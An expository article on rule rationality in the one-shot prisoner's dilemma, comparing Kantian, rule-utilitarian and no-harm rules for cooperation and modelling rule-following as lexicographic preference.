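# Rule rationality in the prisoner's dilemma

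## The prisoner's dilemma and the idea of acting on a rule

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Game theorists, who use mathematics to study decisions whose results depend on what others decide, use it as their standard model of failed cooperation. Rule rationality is one proposal for how sensible players might escape the dilemma. A rule-rational player first asks which actions a rule permits, then pursues his own payoff using only those actions. If the rule is suitable, two such players may cooperate even though neither cares what the other gets.

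### The game

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked on military strategy for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, usually get credit for discovering the game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), they persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play it a hundred times in a row, to see whether the players would learn to settle on the outcome that game theory predicted. The prison story came from the mathematician Albert Tucker, who wanted an example that an audience of Stanford psychologists could follow. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal. Confessing is better for each suspect whatever his accomplice does, but both would get lighter treatment if both kept quiet than if both confessed.

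The same encyclopedia has a version of the story without police. Bill owns a blue cap but likes red better, and Rose owns a red cap but likes blue better. Each must decide alone whether to hand over their cap or keep it. Suppose each player starts with 1 in their pocket and values their own cap at 1 and the other's cap at 2. If both hand over their caps, each ends with 1 + 2 = 3. If both keep them, each ends with 1 + 1 = 2. If only one hands over a cap, that player ends with 1 and the other ends with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4. This is Game A, in which handing over is "cooperate" and keeping is "defect". Bill's payoff is first in each cell.

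| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Bill defects | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If Rose cooperates, Bill gets 3 for cooperating and 4 for defecting. If she defects, he gets 1 for cooperating and 2 for defecting. Defecting earns him one more in both cases, so he doesn't need to predict her choice, know her payoffs, or know whether she is rational. Game theorists say that defecting strictly dominates cooperating. The same reasoning holds for Rose, and if both follow it, each gets 2, when each would have got 3 if both had cooperated. This happens because defecting raises a player's own payoff by 1 but lowers the other player's by 2.

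Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, an outcome in which no player can gain by changing only his own action. If both players cooperate, either can raise his payoff from 3 to 4 by defecting. If only one cooperates, he can raise his payoff from 1 to 2 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperating lowers his payoff from 2 to 1.

The equilibrium is also not Pareto efficient. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other outcome makes someone better off without making anyone worse off, and mutual cooperation makes both players better off than mutual defection does. Efficient outcomes need not be cooperative, however. The outcome in which Bill gets both caps is efficient too, since every other outcome gives him less than 4. Three of the four outcomes in Game A are efficient, so a theory that selects mutual cooperation needs a criterion beyond efficiency.

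The general form replaces the numbers with letters: T, the temptation to defect on a cooperator; R, the reward for mutual cooperation; P, the punishment for mutual defection; and S, the "sucker's" payoff for cooperating with a defector. A prisoner's dilemma is any such game with T > R > P > S. The inequalities T > R and P > S make defecting dominant, and R > P means that mutual defection leaves both players worse off than mutual cooperation. This argument depends only on the order of the payoffs. The size of the gaps between them matters when players choose at random or are unsure whom they face.

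Bill and Rose play a one-shot game. Each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, and nothing that happens afterwards depends on what they did. This excludes reputation, since nobody will hear that Bill kept his cap, and a second meeting at which Rose could retaliate. It also excludes enforceable contracts, which is what game theorists mean when they call a game "non-cooperative". Each of these would alter the payoffs. If a court imposed a fine of 2 on anyone who kept a cap, for instance, defecting would yield 2 against a cooperator and nothing against a defector, and both players would hand over their caps. The standard way out of the dilemma is to repeat the game. When two players expect to meet again with no known last round, each can punish a defection later, and steady cooperation can be a Nash equilibrium of the longer game. John Nash pointed this out in comments on a draft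 of Flood's report. He also warned that the behaviour of the two colleagues over a hundred rounds did not show that defecting would be irrational in a single one.

### Changing what players want, or how they choose

One way to get cooperation in the one-shot game is to change what the players want. Suppose Bill and Rose each value the other's payoff as highly as their own. Each then adds the two numbers in every cell, which changes the table.

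| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates | 6, 6 | 5, 5 |
| Bill defects | 5, 5 | 4, 4 |

Cooperating is now better for Bill whatever Rose does, by 6 to 5 or by 5 to 4. Economists call such wants other-regarding preferences, which include altruism, dislike of inequality and the wish to repay kindness. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail (2022) observe in *No-harm principle, rationality, and Pareto optimality in games* that models of this type turn a prisoner's dilemma in material payoffs into a different game in utilities, the numbers that stand for what the players care about. Mutual cooperation can then be a Nash equilibrium, but only of the new game. This explains well why kind people cooperate, but it gives players who are not kind no reason to do so.

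The other way leaves the payoff table unchanged. The economist John Roemer, the chief advocate of this approach, insists that people constantly confuse cooperation with altruism. His example in *How we cooperate … perhaps* (2015) is two people who build a house so that each can live in it. Neither has to care whether the other has a home, because building together is the only way to get one. Roemer therefore keeps the players' preferences self-interested and changes how they choose. A payoff maximiser takes the other player's action as fixed and picks his best reply to it, whereas Roemer's cooperator picks the action he would most like everyone to take. In Game A, if Bill has to pick one action for both players, he compares the 3 he gets if both cooperate with the 2 he gets if both defect, so he cooperates. He still prefers 4 to 3, and he still has no interest in what Rose gets.

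Hargreaves Heap and Ismail also leave the players' preferences unchanged, but their rule limits which actions are permissible. Each player then chooses the permissible action that serves him best. The rule, which they take from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty*, forbids harming others.

This division concerns where a motive goes in the model, which is not quite the same as whether a player is kind or selfish. *The Paradox of Strategic Altruism* (2026) separates motives that are part of a player's preferences from motives that are part of how he chooses a strategy, and it treats altruism itself as the second kind. Two modellers could therefore agree entirely about what motivates Bill and still write down different games for him.

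### Kant's formula and the question it raises

The idea of choosing as if for everyone comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that people act on principles he called maxims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy* gives the full form of a maxim as "I will A in C in order to realize or produce E". Here A stands for the type of action, C for the circumstances and E for the end. Bill's maxim might be "I will keep my cap when someone offers a swap that neither of us can enforce, in order to end up with both caps".

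Kant's formula of universal law tells a person to act only on a maxim that he could at the same time will everyone to act on. That is, before doing something for a reason, he should imagine everybody doing it for that reason and see whether he could still want to go ahead. Bill's plan seems doubtful under this test. If everyone kept their caps in such circumstances, nobody would hand any over, and his plan depends on Rose not following the same plan. How far the maxim fails Kant's own test depends a good deal on its wording. A rule is universalisable if its follower could accept everyone following it.

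Kant and the economists disagree about motive. For Kant, an action has moral worth only when the person does it because duty requires it, so a shopkeeper who is honest because honesty is profitable earns no moral credit. Roemer's cooperator is someone who benefits from cooperating, or would benefit if everybody did it. Roemer calls his procedure Kantian because of its form. Whether it deserves the name is open to argument, but the arithmetic is the same either way.

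Can a rule that everyone could follow lead two players to cooperate in Game A when neither values the other's payoff? If so, have they solved Game A or a different game with the same payoff table?

No rule can make mutual cooperation a Nash equilibrium of Game A, because either player could still switch and collect 4. A "solution" reached by rule must therefore be a solution in some other sense, and its defenders have to say which. A sceptic will also object that a rule is just another preference, since payoffs, properly understood, already include everything a player cares about, even his scruples. If Bill hands over his cap when keeping it would bring him more, then keeping it was not really worth 4 to him, and the modeller has written down the wrong game.

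Hargreaves Heap and Ismail partly accept this objection. They allow that anyone who wants to keep the language of preferences can say the player has a lexicographic preference for following the rule. Such a preference ranks actions the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only when the first letters are the same. An action that keeps the rule beats one that breaks it, however large the payoff from breaking it, and payoffs decide only between actions that do equally well by the rule. But they resist the rest of the objection. They deliberately let payoffs stand for utility, which includes psychological and symbolic losses as well as material ones, and they impose the rule on top of that, without making Rose's payoff part of Bill's.

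Their position fits ordinary experience, since refusing to cheat at cards does not make someone want to win any less. But it requires giving up a convention that many economists value, that people's preferences can be inferred directly from their choices. If a person can want the payoff of 4 and still rule out the only way of getting it, his choices no longer reveal how he ranks the outcomes, and the modeller needs some independent evidence of the payoffs.

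### How the idea entered economics

The phrase "Kantian economics" goes back at least to November 1975, when the French economist Jean-Jacques Laffont used it in the subtitle of *Macroeconomic Constraints, Economic Efficiency and Ethics*, a short article in the journal *Economica*.

John Harsanyi reached a similar idea through utilitarianism, the doctrine that right conduct is whatever produces the most benefit for society as a whole. He set it out in 1977 and restated it in *Rule Utilitarianism, Equality, and Justice* (1985). An act utilitarian picks the action that does most good, taking what other utilitarians do as given. A rule utilitarian picks the rule that would do most good if all utilitarians used the same strategy. Roemer's cooperator makes the same assumption. Harsanyi's players, however, are maximising the benefit to society, so he has changed what they want as well as how they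 choose. In Game A the change in wants is enough to produce cooperation, because an act utilitarian has the payoffs in the second table above and cooperates without considering what everyone else would do.

Roemer's proposal is close to this idea without the concern for society. He credits the formulation of his simplest version to Brekke and co-authors, who in 2003 described a person asking which action would maximise social welfare if everyone acted as he did. Roemer kept the assumption that everyone acts alike but had each player consider only his own payoff. In 2010 he introduced Kantian equilibrium for cases where people choose how much of something to do, such as how many hours to fish a shared lake. A player who considers changing his own amount assumes that everyone else will change theirs in proportion. Roemer published a further paper in 2015 and a book, *How We Cooperate*, in 2019.

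He was partly motivated by dissatisfaction with how economists explained cooperation. They either added what he calls "exotic" arguments to preferences, such as a sense of fairness, or treated cooperation as the Nash equilibrium of a complicated game with many stages. He finds the many-stage explanations somewhat Ptolemaic, meaning that they add complications to save a theory of non-cooperation. He also finds it incredible that large cooperative ventures could last if everyone in them privately thought like a payoff maximiser. This is more a judgement of plausibility than an argument, and someone who has seen how well repeated games explain small trading communities may disagree.

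Hargreaves Heap and Ismail first circulated their approach in January 2021 in *Liberalism, rationality, and Pareto optimality*, which contrasted players who may choose any available action with players who must not harm others. By the 2022 version, they were describing the no-harm principle as akin to "a version of rule rationality" and giving Kant's categorical imperative, his name for the supreme principle of morality, as another example. The use of "rule rationality" in the prisoner's dilemma to mean putting a rule ahead of payoffs comes from that version.

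The term "rule rationality" already had a quite different meaning. In an August 2008 lecture, *Rule Rationality vs. Act Rationality*, the game theorist Robert Aumann used it for the idea that people adopt rules, by learning or by evolution, that serve their own interests in most situations, and keep following them in unusual situations where the rules don't serve them. His first example was his colleague Reinhard Selten, who carried an umbrella in the Negev desert in summer. Aumann was describing this behavior, not recommending it. Heller and Winter (2015), in *Rule Rationality*, use the term in much the same way, for rules of thumb that bundle different games together.

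The two meanings can imply different choices in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. In Aumann's account, Bill hands over his cap because handing over caps has generally worked out well, but he would do well to keep it once he learns that Rose is leaving town for good. In Hargreaves Heap and Ismail's account, the news about Rose makes no difference to Bill.

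## Choosing the rule and checking it against Kant

Bill has to choose a rule before he can put it ahead of his payoffs. The main candidates are Kant's test of maxims, Roemer's rule, the utilitarian rule of Harsanyi and of Brekke and co-authors, and Hargreaves Heap and Ismail's rule against harm. The table lists them in that order.

| Rule | What Bill asks | Answer in Game A |
|---|---|---|
| Kant's test | Could I will that everyone act on my maxim? | Depends on the maxim |
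| What I would like everyone to do | What do I get if we both do this? | Cooperate, for 3 rather than 2 |
| What is best in total | What do we get together if we both do this? | Cooperate, for 6 rather than 4 |
| No harm | Does this leave Rose worse off? | Depends on the reference point |

Roemer's rule and the utilitarian one always pick the same action in Game A, because players who act alike get the same payoff and the total is therefore twice what Bill gets. The rules can pick different actions when the players value the caps differently. Suppose Rose doesn't much like blue and values Bill's cap at only 0.5. A swap then takes Bill from 2 to 3 and Rose from 2 to 1.5. The total rises from 4 to 4.5, so a rule-utilitarian Rose hands over her cap at a loss. Under Roemer's rule she keeps it, because she would most like both of them to keep their caps.

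An act utilitarian already cooperates in Game A, so Harsanyi's reason for wanting a rule is easier to see in a game with a larger temptation to defect. Suppose a player gets 8 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. If Bill is an act utilitarian and expects Rose to cooperate, he defects, because the total is then 8 instead of 6. If Rose reasons the same way about Bill, both defect and the total is 2. Rule utilitarians must all use the same strategy, so they compare a total of 6 from mutual cooperation with 2 from mutual defection and cooperate, provided the rule cannot tell them to choose at random.

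The no-harm rule needs a reference point from which to measure harm. If Bill and Rose are both cooperating, Bill's switch to defecting lowers Rose's payoff from 3 to 1, which the rule forbids, but if both are already defecting, he harms nobody by keeping his cap. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail built a formal model to deal with this problem.

### Two maxims of defection

Kant thought a maxim could fail his test in two ways. Some maxims cannot even be conceived as universal laws, a failure commentators call a contradiction in conception. Others can be, but anyone who willed them as laws would be at odds with his own will, a failure called a contradiction in the will.

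Philosophers disagree about what the contradiction consists of. Korsgaard (1985), in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, sorts their answers into three. On the logical reading, the action becomes impossible when everyone does it. On the teleological reading, universal action conflicts with some natural purpose. On the practical reading, which she defends, the action would no longer achieve its purpose if everyone used it for that purpose. Her main example, taken from Kant, is a man who borrows money on a promise he knows he can't keep. His method works only because most people don't use it, and if everyone in need did, nobody would believe such promises and he would not get his loan.

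Bill's plan to end up with both caps fails in the same way, because it works only if Rose does not have the same plan. On Korsgaard's reading, his maxim therefore contains a contradiction in conception.

Hegel objected to Kant that a world without deposits contains no contradiction, and someone could say the same about a world without cap swaps. Korsgaard replies that the contradiction is in the person who plans to exploit the practice, because he wants it to exist and also wills a world in which it has disappeared.

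The defector in game theory textbooks, by contrast, defects because it leaves him better off whatever the other player does, so he doesn't need to hope that Rose will be trusting. His maxim might be to keep his cap when someone offers a swap that neither side can enforce, in order not to end up with less than he started with. If everyone acts on that maxim, Rose and Bill both keep their caps. Bill then has 2, which is what he wanted, so the maxim passes Kant's test.

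Braham and van Hees (2012), in *Constructing the Formula of Universal Law*, write a maxim as a pair: the actions a person intends in each situation, and the outcomes he intends by them. A maxim fails if, in some situation, not everyone can act on it or everyone's acting on it rules out the intended outcome. So a maxim passes if everyone can act on it and the action by itself guarantees the intended outcome. This cautious Bill passes, because keeping his cap guarantees him at least 2 whatever Rose does. Braham and van Hees also prove that a player passes if he always plays equilibrium actions and intends equilibrium outcomes, and they give ethical egoism as the example. In Game A, such a player defects, intends 2 for each player, and gets it. Utilitarianism also passes, so the test, at least in this form, can't distinguish an egoist from a utilitarian.

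The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whose 1975 book *Acting on Principle* strongly influenced Korsgaard, checks a maxim together with its contrary. If the maxim fails and the contrary passes, acting on the maxim is wrong. If both pass, as with buying clockwork trains and never buying them, either is merely permissible. If both fail, she also counts both as permissible. For example, not everyone can buy clockwork trains without ever selling them, and not everyone can sell them without buying, yet neither habit seems wrong. By this scheme, Bill acts wrongly if he keeps his cap to get Rose's as well. If he keeps it as a precaution, his maxim and its contrary both pass, so he may keep it or not.

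The remaining test is the contradiction in the will. Korsgaard suggests that some purposes belong to any will, such as pursuing its ends effectively and being free to adopt new ones. A maxim fails when its universal adoption would defeat one of these purposes. Kant's example is indifference to others, which fails because everyone will need help at some time. Universal caution about cap swaps would defeat nothing so important. But if nobody would ever risk anything on an exchange that no court could enforce, much human cooperation would vanish, and a case for a contradiction in the will becomes plausible. Even then, the resulting duty would be of a weaker kind.

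### White's argument that Kant does not require cooperation

Kantians distinguish perfect duties from imperfect ones. A perfect duty, such as the duty not to lie, rules out particular actions and allows no exceptions for convenience. An imperfect duty, such as beneficence, requires a person to adopt an end, in this case the good of others, but lets them judge how, when and how much to promote it. Perfect duties normally come from contradictions in conception, and imperfect duties from contradictions in the will.

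White (2009) uses this distinction in *Kantian Ethics and the Prisoners' Dilemma* to argue that Kant's theory contains no specific duty to cooperate, contrary to the common assumption that a Kantian would. He spells out the steps in *Kantian Ethics, Economics, and Decision-Making*, a chapter of a 2011 book. Both players can defect at once, and often do, so universal defection is conceivable and there is no perfect duty against defecting. A person can also will universal defection without contradiction, unless defection threatens serious harm. Beneficence is a reason to cooperate, since cooperating always raises the other player's payoff. But cooperating also lowers the cooperator's own payoff, and an imperfect duty never requires any particular sacrifice, so cooperation is kind and perhaps admirable, but optional.

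White argues partly against the economist Amartya Sen, who wrote that mutual refusal to confess is "the only universal law that each prisoner would like". White answers that both prisoners would prefer a world of mutual cooperation, but Kant asks what they can will without contradiction, and their preferences don't settle that.

White also considers Kant's formula of humanity, which tells people to treat humanity, in themselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. He argues that Bill can defect on Rose without merely using her, because Kant's standard is whether she *could* agree to Bill's end, even if she would not. Force and deception fail this standard because they leave the victim no chance to agree or refuse, but the rules of the game exclude both. Rose knows the payoffs, chooses freely and understands that Bill is out for himself. White compares Bill to a firm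 that takes a rival's customers by honestly cutting its prices.

This argument is good for the cautious defector, and the formal result above supports it. It is much weaker for the opportunist. White says that the liar's fault is to need a licence that he can't grant to everyone else, because lying works only if few people lie. Bill needs the same kind of licence when he keeps his cap in the hope of getting both. White reaches a different verdict on defection because he tests only the action, which both players can perform together, and leaves out its purpose.

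White can reply that a lie is useless when everyone lies, whereas defecting still gets Bill one more than cooperating would when everyone defects. Defection as such doesn't depend on other people's honesty, though the extra 2 that he gets from a cooperator does.

Kant's own remarks on free riders don't clearly settle the matter either. Piper (2012), in *Kant's Two Solutions to the Free Rider Problem*, describes a person who promises to obey common rules while intending to break them when it pays, and so exploits everyone else's restraint. One of the two solutions she finds in Kant is that keeping promises is a perfect duty. But unlike her free rider, Bill and Rose have not agreed to anything. For Sensen (2014), the question is whether I am making an exception for myself to a rule that I regard as objectively necessary, and Bill can fairly answer that he has never regarded handing over caps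 as necessary. To show that Bill is free-riding, a Kantian must first show that he was bound by some rule.

Salmieri, who doesn't claim to be a Kant scholar, calls some of White's reading of Kant idiosyncratic in *Kant vs. White on Conflicts of Duty* (Cato Unbound, 2016), in particular the view that an imperfect duty can sometimes outweigh a perfect one. The argument about the prisoner's dilemma relies only on the latitude of imperfect duties, which is standard, and not on the view Salmieri disputes.

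White's exception for serious harm is more awkward to model, because multiplying every payoff in Game A by a million doesn't change a game theorist's analysis. But for a Kantian, two neighbours with caps and two countries that share a water supply may face different duties although their payoff tables have the same structure.

### The problem of description

Korsgaard insists that a maxim include the person's reason, since Kant's formula tests whether reasons are sufficient. "Defect" therefore isn't yet a maxim, and people could defect on many different maxims. If Bill's maxim is to defect in order to profit from every exchange he enters, it fails the test badly, because nobody would trade in a world where everyone acted on it.

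The rule "Defect when nobody can punish me" is narrower. If everyone followed it, shops and contracts would carry on and only unenforceable swaps would disappear. Universal adoption would therefore do less damage, but the verdict on each Bill stays the same. The opportunist still needs trusting people and has willed a rule that would eliminate them, while the cautious man still gets the 2 he wanted.

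Many decent people seem to have the maxim "Cooperate only with cooperators" in mind. If Bill's purpose is to get 3, the maxim passes Kant's test, since two people who follow it can both hand over their caps. But they can also both keep their caps and still follow the maxim, since each has declined to cooperate with a defector. Universal obedience is therefore compatible with the outcome the maxim was meant to avoid. In a one-shot game, Bill must also choose before he knows whether Rose is a cooperator, so he needs a further rule about acting on a guess.

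A determined defector can keep narrowing his maxim. Suppose Bill resolves to keep his cap whenever a left-handed woman offers him a swap on a Tuesday. Everyone could do this and hardly any swaps would be affected, so his scheme for getting both caps would still work. Korsgaard says such tailored maxims "not so much pass as evade universalization". Kantians reply that Bill must test the reason he really acts on, and that Tuesday is not that reason. A defender might say he can find no trick that gets round this, but the reply makes the verdict depend on Bill's motive, which a payoff table doesn't show.

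Honest description doesn't remove every difficulty. In *From Supervenience to "Universal Law"*, Forschler argues that Kant began by requiring that whatever justifies an action for one person must justify it for anyone in the same conditions, but replaced this with a different requirement when he stated the formula. Some wrong maxims pass as a result, because the formula has people imagine that everyone complies. In the prisoner's dilemma, "Hand over your cap to anyone who proposes a swap" works very well if everyone complies, but someone who has checked only that case still doesn't know what to do if Rose has announced that she will keep hers.

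Economists run into the description problem too. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, study a game in which two players decide how much to contribute to something they share. If a Kantian player applies Roemer's test of proportional changes to whole contributions, he contributes more than a payoff maximiser would, and he earns less than a payoff maximiser he plays against. He also earns less than he would if both players were payoff maximisers.

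Suppose instead that the Kantian counts only the part of each contribution above what a payoff maximiser would give. This changes only the description of what everyone is to do more of. The payoff maximiser's extra contribution is zero, and any multiple of it is still zero. The Kantian can no longer imagine it rising along with his own, so he gives nothing extra either, and the payoff maximiser can no longer free-ride on him. Two Kantians can still reach the efficient outcome.

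### What a loosely Kantian rule can claim

In 2020 several philosophers and economists discussed Roemer's book in the *Erasmus Journal for Philosophy and Economics*. Braham and van Hees, in *Kantian Kantian Optimization*, pointed out that Roemer's theory prescribes an action in a game, whereas Kant's categorical imperative prescribes maxims for choosing actions. Roemer (2020), in *Response to Braham and van Hees, Sher, Vallentyne, and Laslier*, presumed this was correct and admitted he had been ambiguous about whether Kantian optimisation is a moral way to choose or, in some situations, a rational one. Itai Sher's *Normative Aspects of Kantian Equilibrium* (2020) considered the theory as a guide to what people ought to do. Another difficulty, which arises mainly when the players differ, is how to measure the strategies that everyone is supposed to change in the same way.

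The concession on maxims is a large one, because several maxims can pass Kant's test at once, leaving a person free to choose among them, as the cautious Bill is. Roemer's rule picks out the best common action, so in Game A it requires what Kant, on White's reading, only permits. The two also differ in whether they refer to desires. Roemer (2010), in *Kantian Equilibrium*, defines his equilibrium by what players "would like" everyone to do, while the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Universalism in Ethics* (1998) says Kant's principle doesn't refer to desires or consent at all. If Rose's taste in caps changes, the result of Roemer's rule can change too, as it did when she valued the blue one at 0.5.

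*Game-Theoretic Models of Moral and Other-Regarding Agents* (2021) describes the connection with Kant as "quite loose" and mentions rule utilitarianism as another interpretation. That interpretation fits games like Game A, where the two rules agree, though Roemer's player counts only his own payoff. Mill's reading of Kant is disputable, but it describes Roemer's rule better. Mill complained that Kant never finds a contradiction and shows only that nobody would choose the consequences of universal adoption.

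In answering Mill, Korsgaard notes that one could keep the word "contradiction" by defining a rational person as someone who opposes bad consequences, so that willing a harmful universal practice would contradict his reason. She rejects this because Kant is trying to show that morality follows from rationality, and the definition assumes morality from the start. The same objection applies to a modeller who defines a rational player as one who picks the best common action and then reports that rational players cooperate. The result is true by definition, and a payoff maximiser has no reason to accept the definition.

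A modeller can still say that both players could accept everyone following the rule without caring about each other, since each gets 3 instead of 2. He can also say that if Bill is hoping for both caps, he relies on a restraint that he doesn't show himself. He shouldn't say that Kant requires cooperation in Game A, or that every defector contradicts himself. He should state the maxim in full, with its circumstances and purpose, because otherwise other people will supply their own.

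White describes one way to make cooperation a Kantian duty. He adds a stage before the game in which Bill and Rose can each promise to hand over their caps if the other promises the same. The payoffs don't change, so a payoff maximiser would promise and then keep his cap. A Kantian who has promised must hand his over, because false promising is the clearest case of a maxim that fails Kant's test. Neither has a duty to promise, but two Kantians have a selfish reason to do so, since it gets each of them 3. This works only if each knows the other is a Kantian, because anyone can make the promise.

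## Ranking the rule above the payoffs

A Kantian who has promised to hand over his cap does so whether keeping it would bring him 4 or 4,000. A model of such a player adds a mark, r, to the payoff table for each action, equal to 1 if the rule permits the action and 0 if the rule forbids it. Bill ranks his actions lexicographically, first by r and then, only when the marks are equal, by his own payoff given what he expects Rose to do.

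If the rule permits any action, this amounts to choosing the permitted action with the highest payoff, since all permitted actions have the mark 1. Hargreaves Heap and Ismail compare their players to the consumers of economic theory, who buy what they like best within their budgets.

In Game A, Roemer's rule of doing what one would most like everyone to do gives cooperating a 1 and defecting a 0. A player who ranks that rule first always cooperates, and a payoff maximiser always defects. There are four possible pairings, with Bill's payoff first:

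| | Rose follows the rule | Rose maximises her payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Bill follows the rule | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Bill maximises his payoff | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Two followers get 3 each, without a promise and without knowing anything about each other. When a follower meets a defector, the follower gets 1 and the defector gets 4. These are the payoffs of Game A, with kinds of player in place of actions, so choosing what kind of player to be is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever kind of player Rose is, Bill gets one more by being a payoff maximiser, so a lone follower in a population of defectors does worse than the defectors.

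Under the maxim "Cooperate only with cooperators", the marks depend on what Bill expects Rose to do. If he expects her to cooperate, cooperating is his only permitted action. If he expects her to defect, he may do either, and he defects because that gets him 2 instead of 1. So two people with this maxim can still both end up keeping their caps. In 1967 Sen called this kind of situation the assurance problem and contrasted it with the isolation paradox, which is a prisoner's dilemma with many players. As Hammond explains in *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (2008), defecting is always better for the individual in the isolation paradox, while in the assurance problem cooperating is better if everyone else cooperates, so the obstacle is a lack of confidence in each other.

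### A bonus for doing one's duty

Many economists would rather give Bill a taste for doing his duty. Suppose we add a bonus of d to his payoff whenever he cooperates. He then compares 3 + d with 4 if Rose cooperates, and 1 + d with 2 if she defects. Either way, he cooperates when d is at least 1, provided he settles ties in favour of duty. When d is that large, we can't tell him apart from the lexicographic player by their choices in Game A.

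Bill and the lexicographic player can act differently when the stakes change. If every payoff in Game A is multiplied by ten, Bill compares 30 + d with 40, or 10 + d with 20. A bonus of 1 is no longer enough, and he defects unless d is at least 10. The lexicographic player still cooperates, because the marks haven't changed and they settle his choice before he considers the payoffs. Experiments are needed to find out whether real people trade their rules against money.

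The bonus also has odd effects when the amount a player loses by cooperating depends on what the other player does. In Game A that loss is always 1. In Game B the payoffs are 5 for defecting on a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. Game C is the same except that the 5 becomes an 8, the temptation that made Harsanyi's act utilitarians defect. The smallest bonus that makes Bill cooperate in each game is as follows.

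| Game | If Rose cooperates | If Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| A, payoffs times ten | 10 | 10 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | 5 | 1 |

Suppose d is 1.5 and Bill is playing Game B. If he thinks Rose will hand over her cap with probability p, keeping his own earns him 1 + p more than handing it over, before the bonus d is counted. He therefore hands it over only when p is no more than a half. This means he cooperates with people he distrusts and cheats people he trusts, which is not what people usually mean by a sense of duty. Two such players have an equilibrium in which one cooperates and the other defects.

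Hammond describes a different bonus, based on the "warm glow" that the economist James Andreoni used to explain why people give to public causes. A cooperator in a large group gives extra weight to his own contribution, so he values the result as if more of the group were cooperating than really are. If he gives it enough weight, and few others are cooperating, defecting no longer dominates. Hammond objects that this device and others like it only change the payoff function.

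The example with the stakes assumes that the payoffs have a unit, but in the standard dilemma only their order matters. Hausman (2015), in *Taking the Prisoner's Dilemma seriously*, illustrates this by replacing one player's 4 with 12 and the other's with 12,468, which doesn't change the game. The lexicographic player's choice doesn't change either. But a player with a duty bonus whose 4 became 12,468 would need d to be at least 12,465 to keep cooperating with a cooperator. So anyone who uses the bonus model has to specify a common scale for duty and payoff, such as money.

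The lexicographic model avoids this problem, but only because Bill won't break the rule for any payoff. *Morality, Prudence, Desire*, a blog post on the philosopher Michael Huemer's *Ethical Intuitionism*, explains why economists distrust preferences of this kind. Someone who put length of life ahead of everything else would have to spend all their time and money protecting themselves, and couldn't take even a tiny risk for great joy. Huemer nevertheless proposes that everyone should put morality first, prudence second and desire third.

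The two cases differ in how often the first criterion produces a tie. A person can nearly always do something to live slightly longer, so joy almost never affects the choice. A rule that an action can only keep or break leaves most choices tied. Bill can wear his cap or sell it without breaking the rule about swaps, so he chooses between them by payoff. That makes lexicographic rule-following much easier to live with than the lifespan example suggests, although Bill will still look foolish in the rare case where keeping the rule greatly lowers his payoff and barely helps Rose.

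### Turning the ranking into numbers

Economists like to represent preferences by a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number so that better outcomes get higher numbers. It is often said that lexicographic preferences have no such function. For Bill, this is false. Game A has only four outcomes, and he ranks them in this order: both cooperate, he cooperates alone, he defects alone, both defect. Numbering them 4, 3, 2 and 1 does the job. If Rose follows the rule as well, the table becomes:

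| | Rose cooperates | Rose defects |
|---|---|---|
| Bill cooperates | 4, 4 | 3, 2 |
| Bill defects | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Numerical scores can still represent Bill's ranking if his payoff can be any positive amount, as long as there are only two marks. The score for a payoff of x is x/(1 + x) plus the mark. Since x/(1 + x) is always below 1, no payoff can outweigh the mark. Cooperating for a payoff of 1 scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5, while defecting for a payoff of a million scores just under 1 because its mark is 0.

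Suppose the mark can also vary continuously. Rose lends Bill a bag of sugar, for example, and he cares first about what fraction of it he returns and second about his own payoff. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that no utility function can represent a ranking of this kind. For any given fraction, Bill prefers returning it for a payoff of 4 to returning it for a payoff of 3, so a utility function must leave a gap between the numbers it assigns to those two outcomes. Every such gap contains a rational number, which is a ratio of whole numbers. Both numbers for a larger fraction must be higher than both numbers for a smaller one, so the gaps never overlap, and every fraction needs a rational number of its own. But a continuous line has more points than there are rational numbers, so no such utility function can exist.

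Chance causes trouble even when there are only two marks. Game theorists usually want the utility of a risky option to be the average of the utilities of its possible results, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Bill can either keep the rule for certain and get 1, or take a risk with a 99% chance of keeping the rule and getting 3 and a 1% chance of breaking it and getting 4. On the scale above, the safe option scores 1.5 and the risky one about 1.74, so Bill takes the risk if he goes by the average. A player who puts the rule first in the strictest sense would refuse it. Changing the scale doesn't help, because on any scale the average favours the risk once the chance of a breach is small enough. The strict follower's utilities can therefore order the outcomes, but a modeller can't use them to calculate expected values.

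### When the rule doesn't decide, and when rules collide

If the rule permits both actions, both score 1 and Bill chooses by payoff, so he defects even if he cares about the rule more than anything else. On White's reading of Kant, this happens in Game A because there is no specific duty to cooperate. Two conscientious Kantians of White's kind who break the tie only by self-interest therefore get 2 each.

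White's Kantians also have a duty of beneficence, which a modeller might rank second, ahead of payoff. Beneficence would then always break the tie in favour of cooperating, because cooperating always does more for Rose than defecting. This makes it a strict requirement and removes the latitude that made it an imperfect duty. The marks can represent kindness as permitted or required of Bill, but not as something he should show sometimes.

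Hammond raises a similar problem for rules about groups. It is rarely best for everyone to vote, because beyond some number an extra vote isn't worth the trouble of casting it. The best rule then tells each person to cooperate with a certain probability, which depends on what everyone else does. Suppose the ideal is 60 per cent, half the population follow the rule, and the rest cooperate 40 per cent of the time. The followers must then cooperate 80 per cent of the time to bring the average to 60. Hammond contrasts these followers with a rigid rule utilitarian who cooperates regardless, even when nearly everyone else defects and cooperating harms him more than it helps others.

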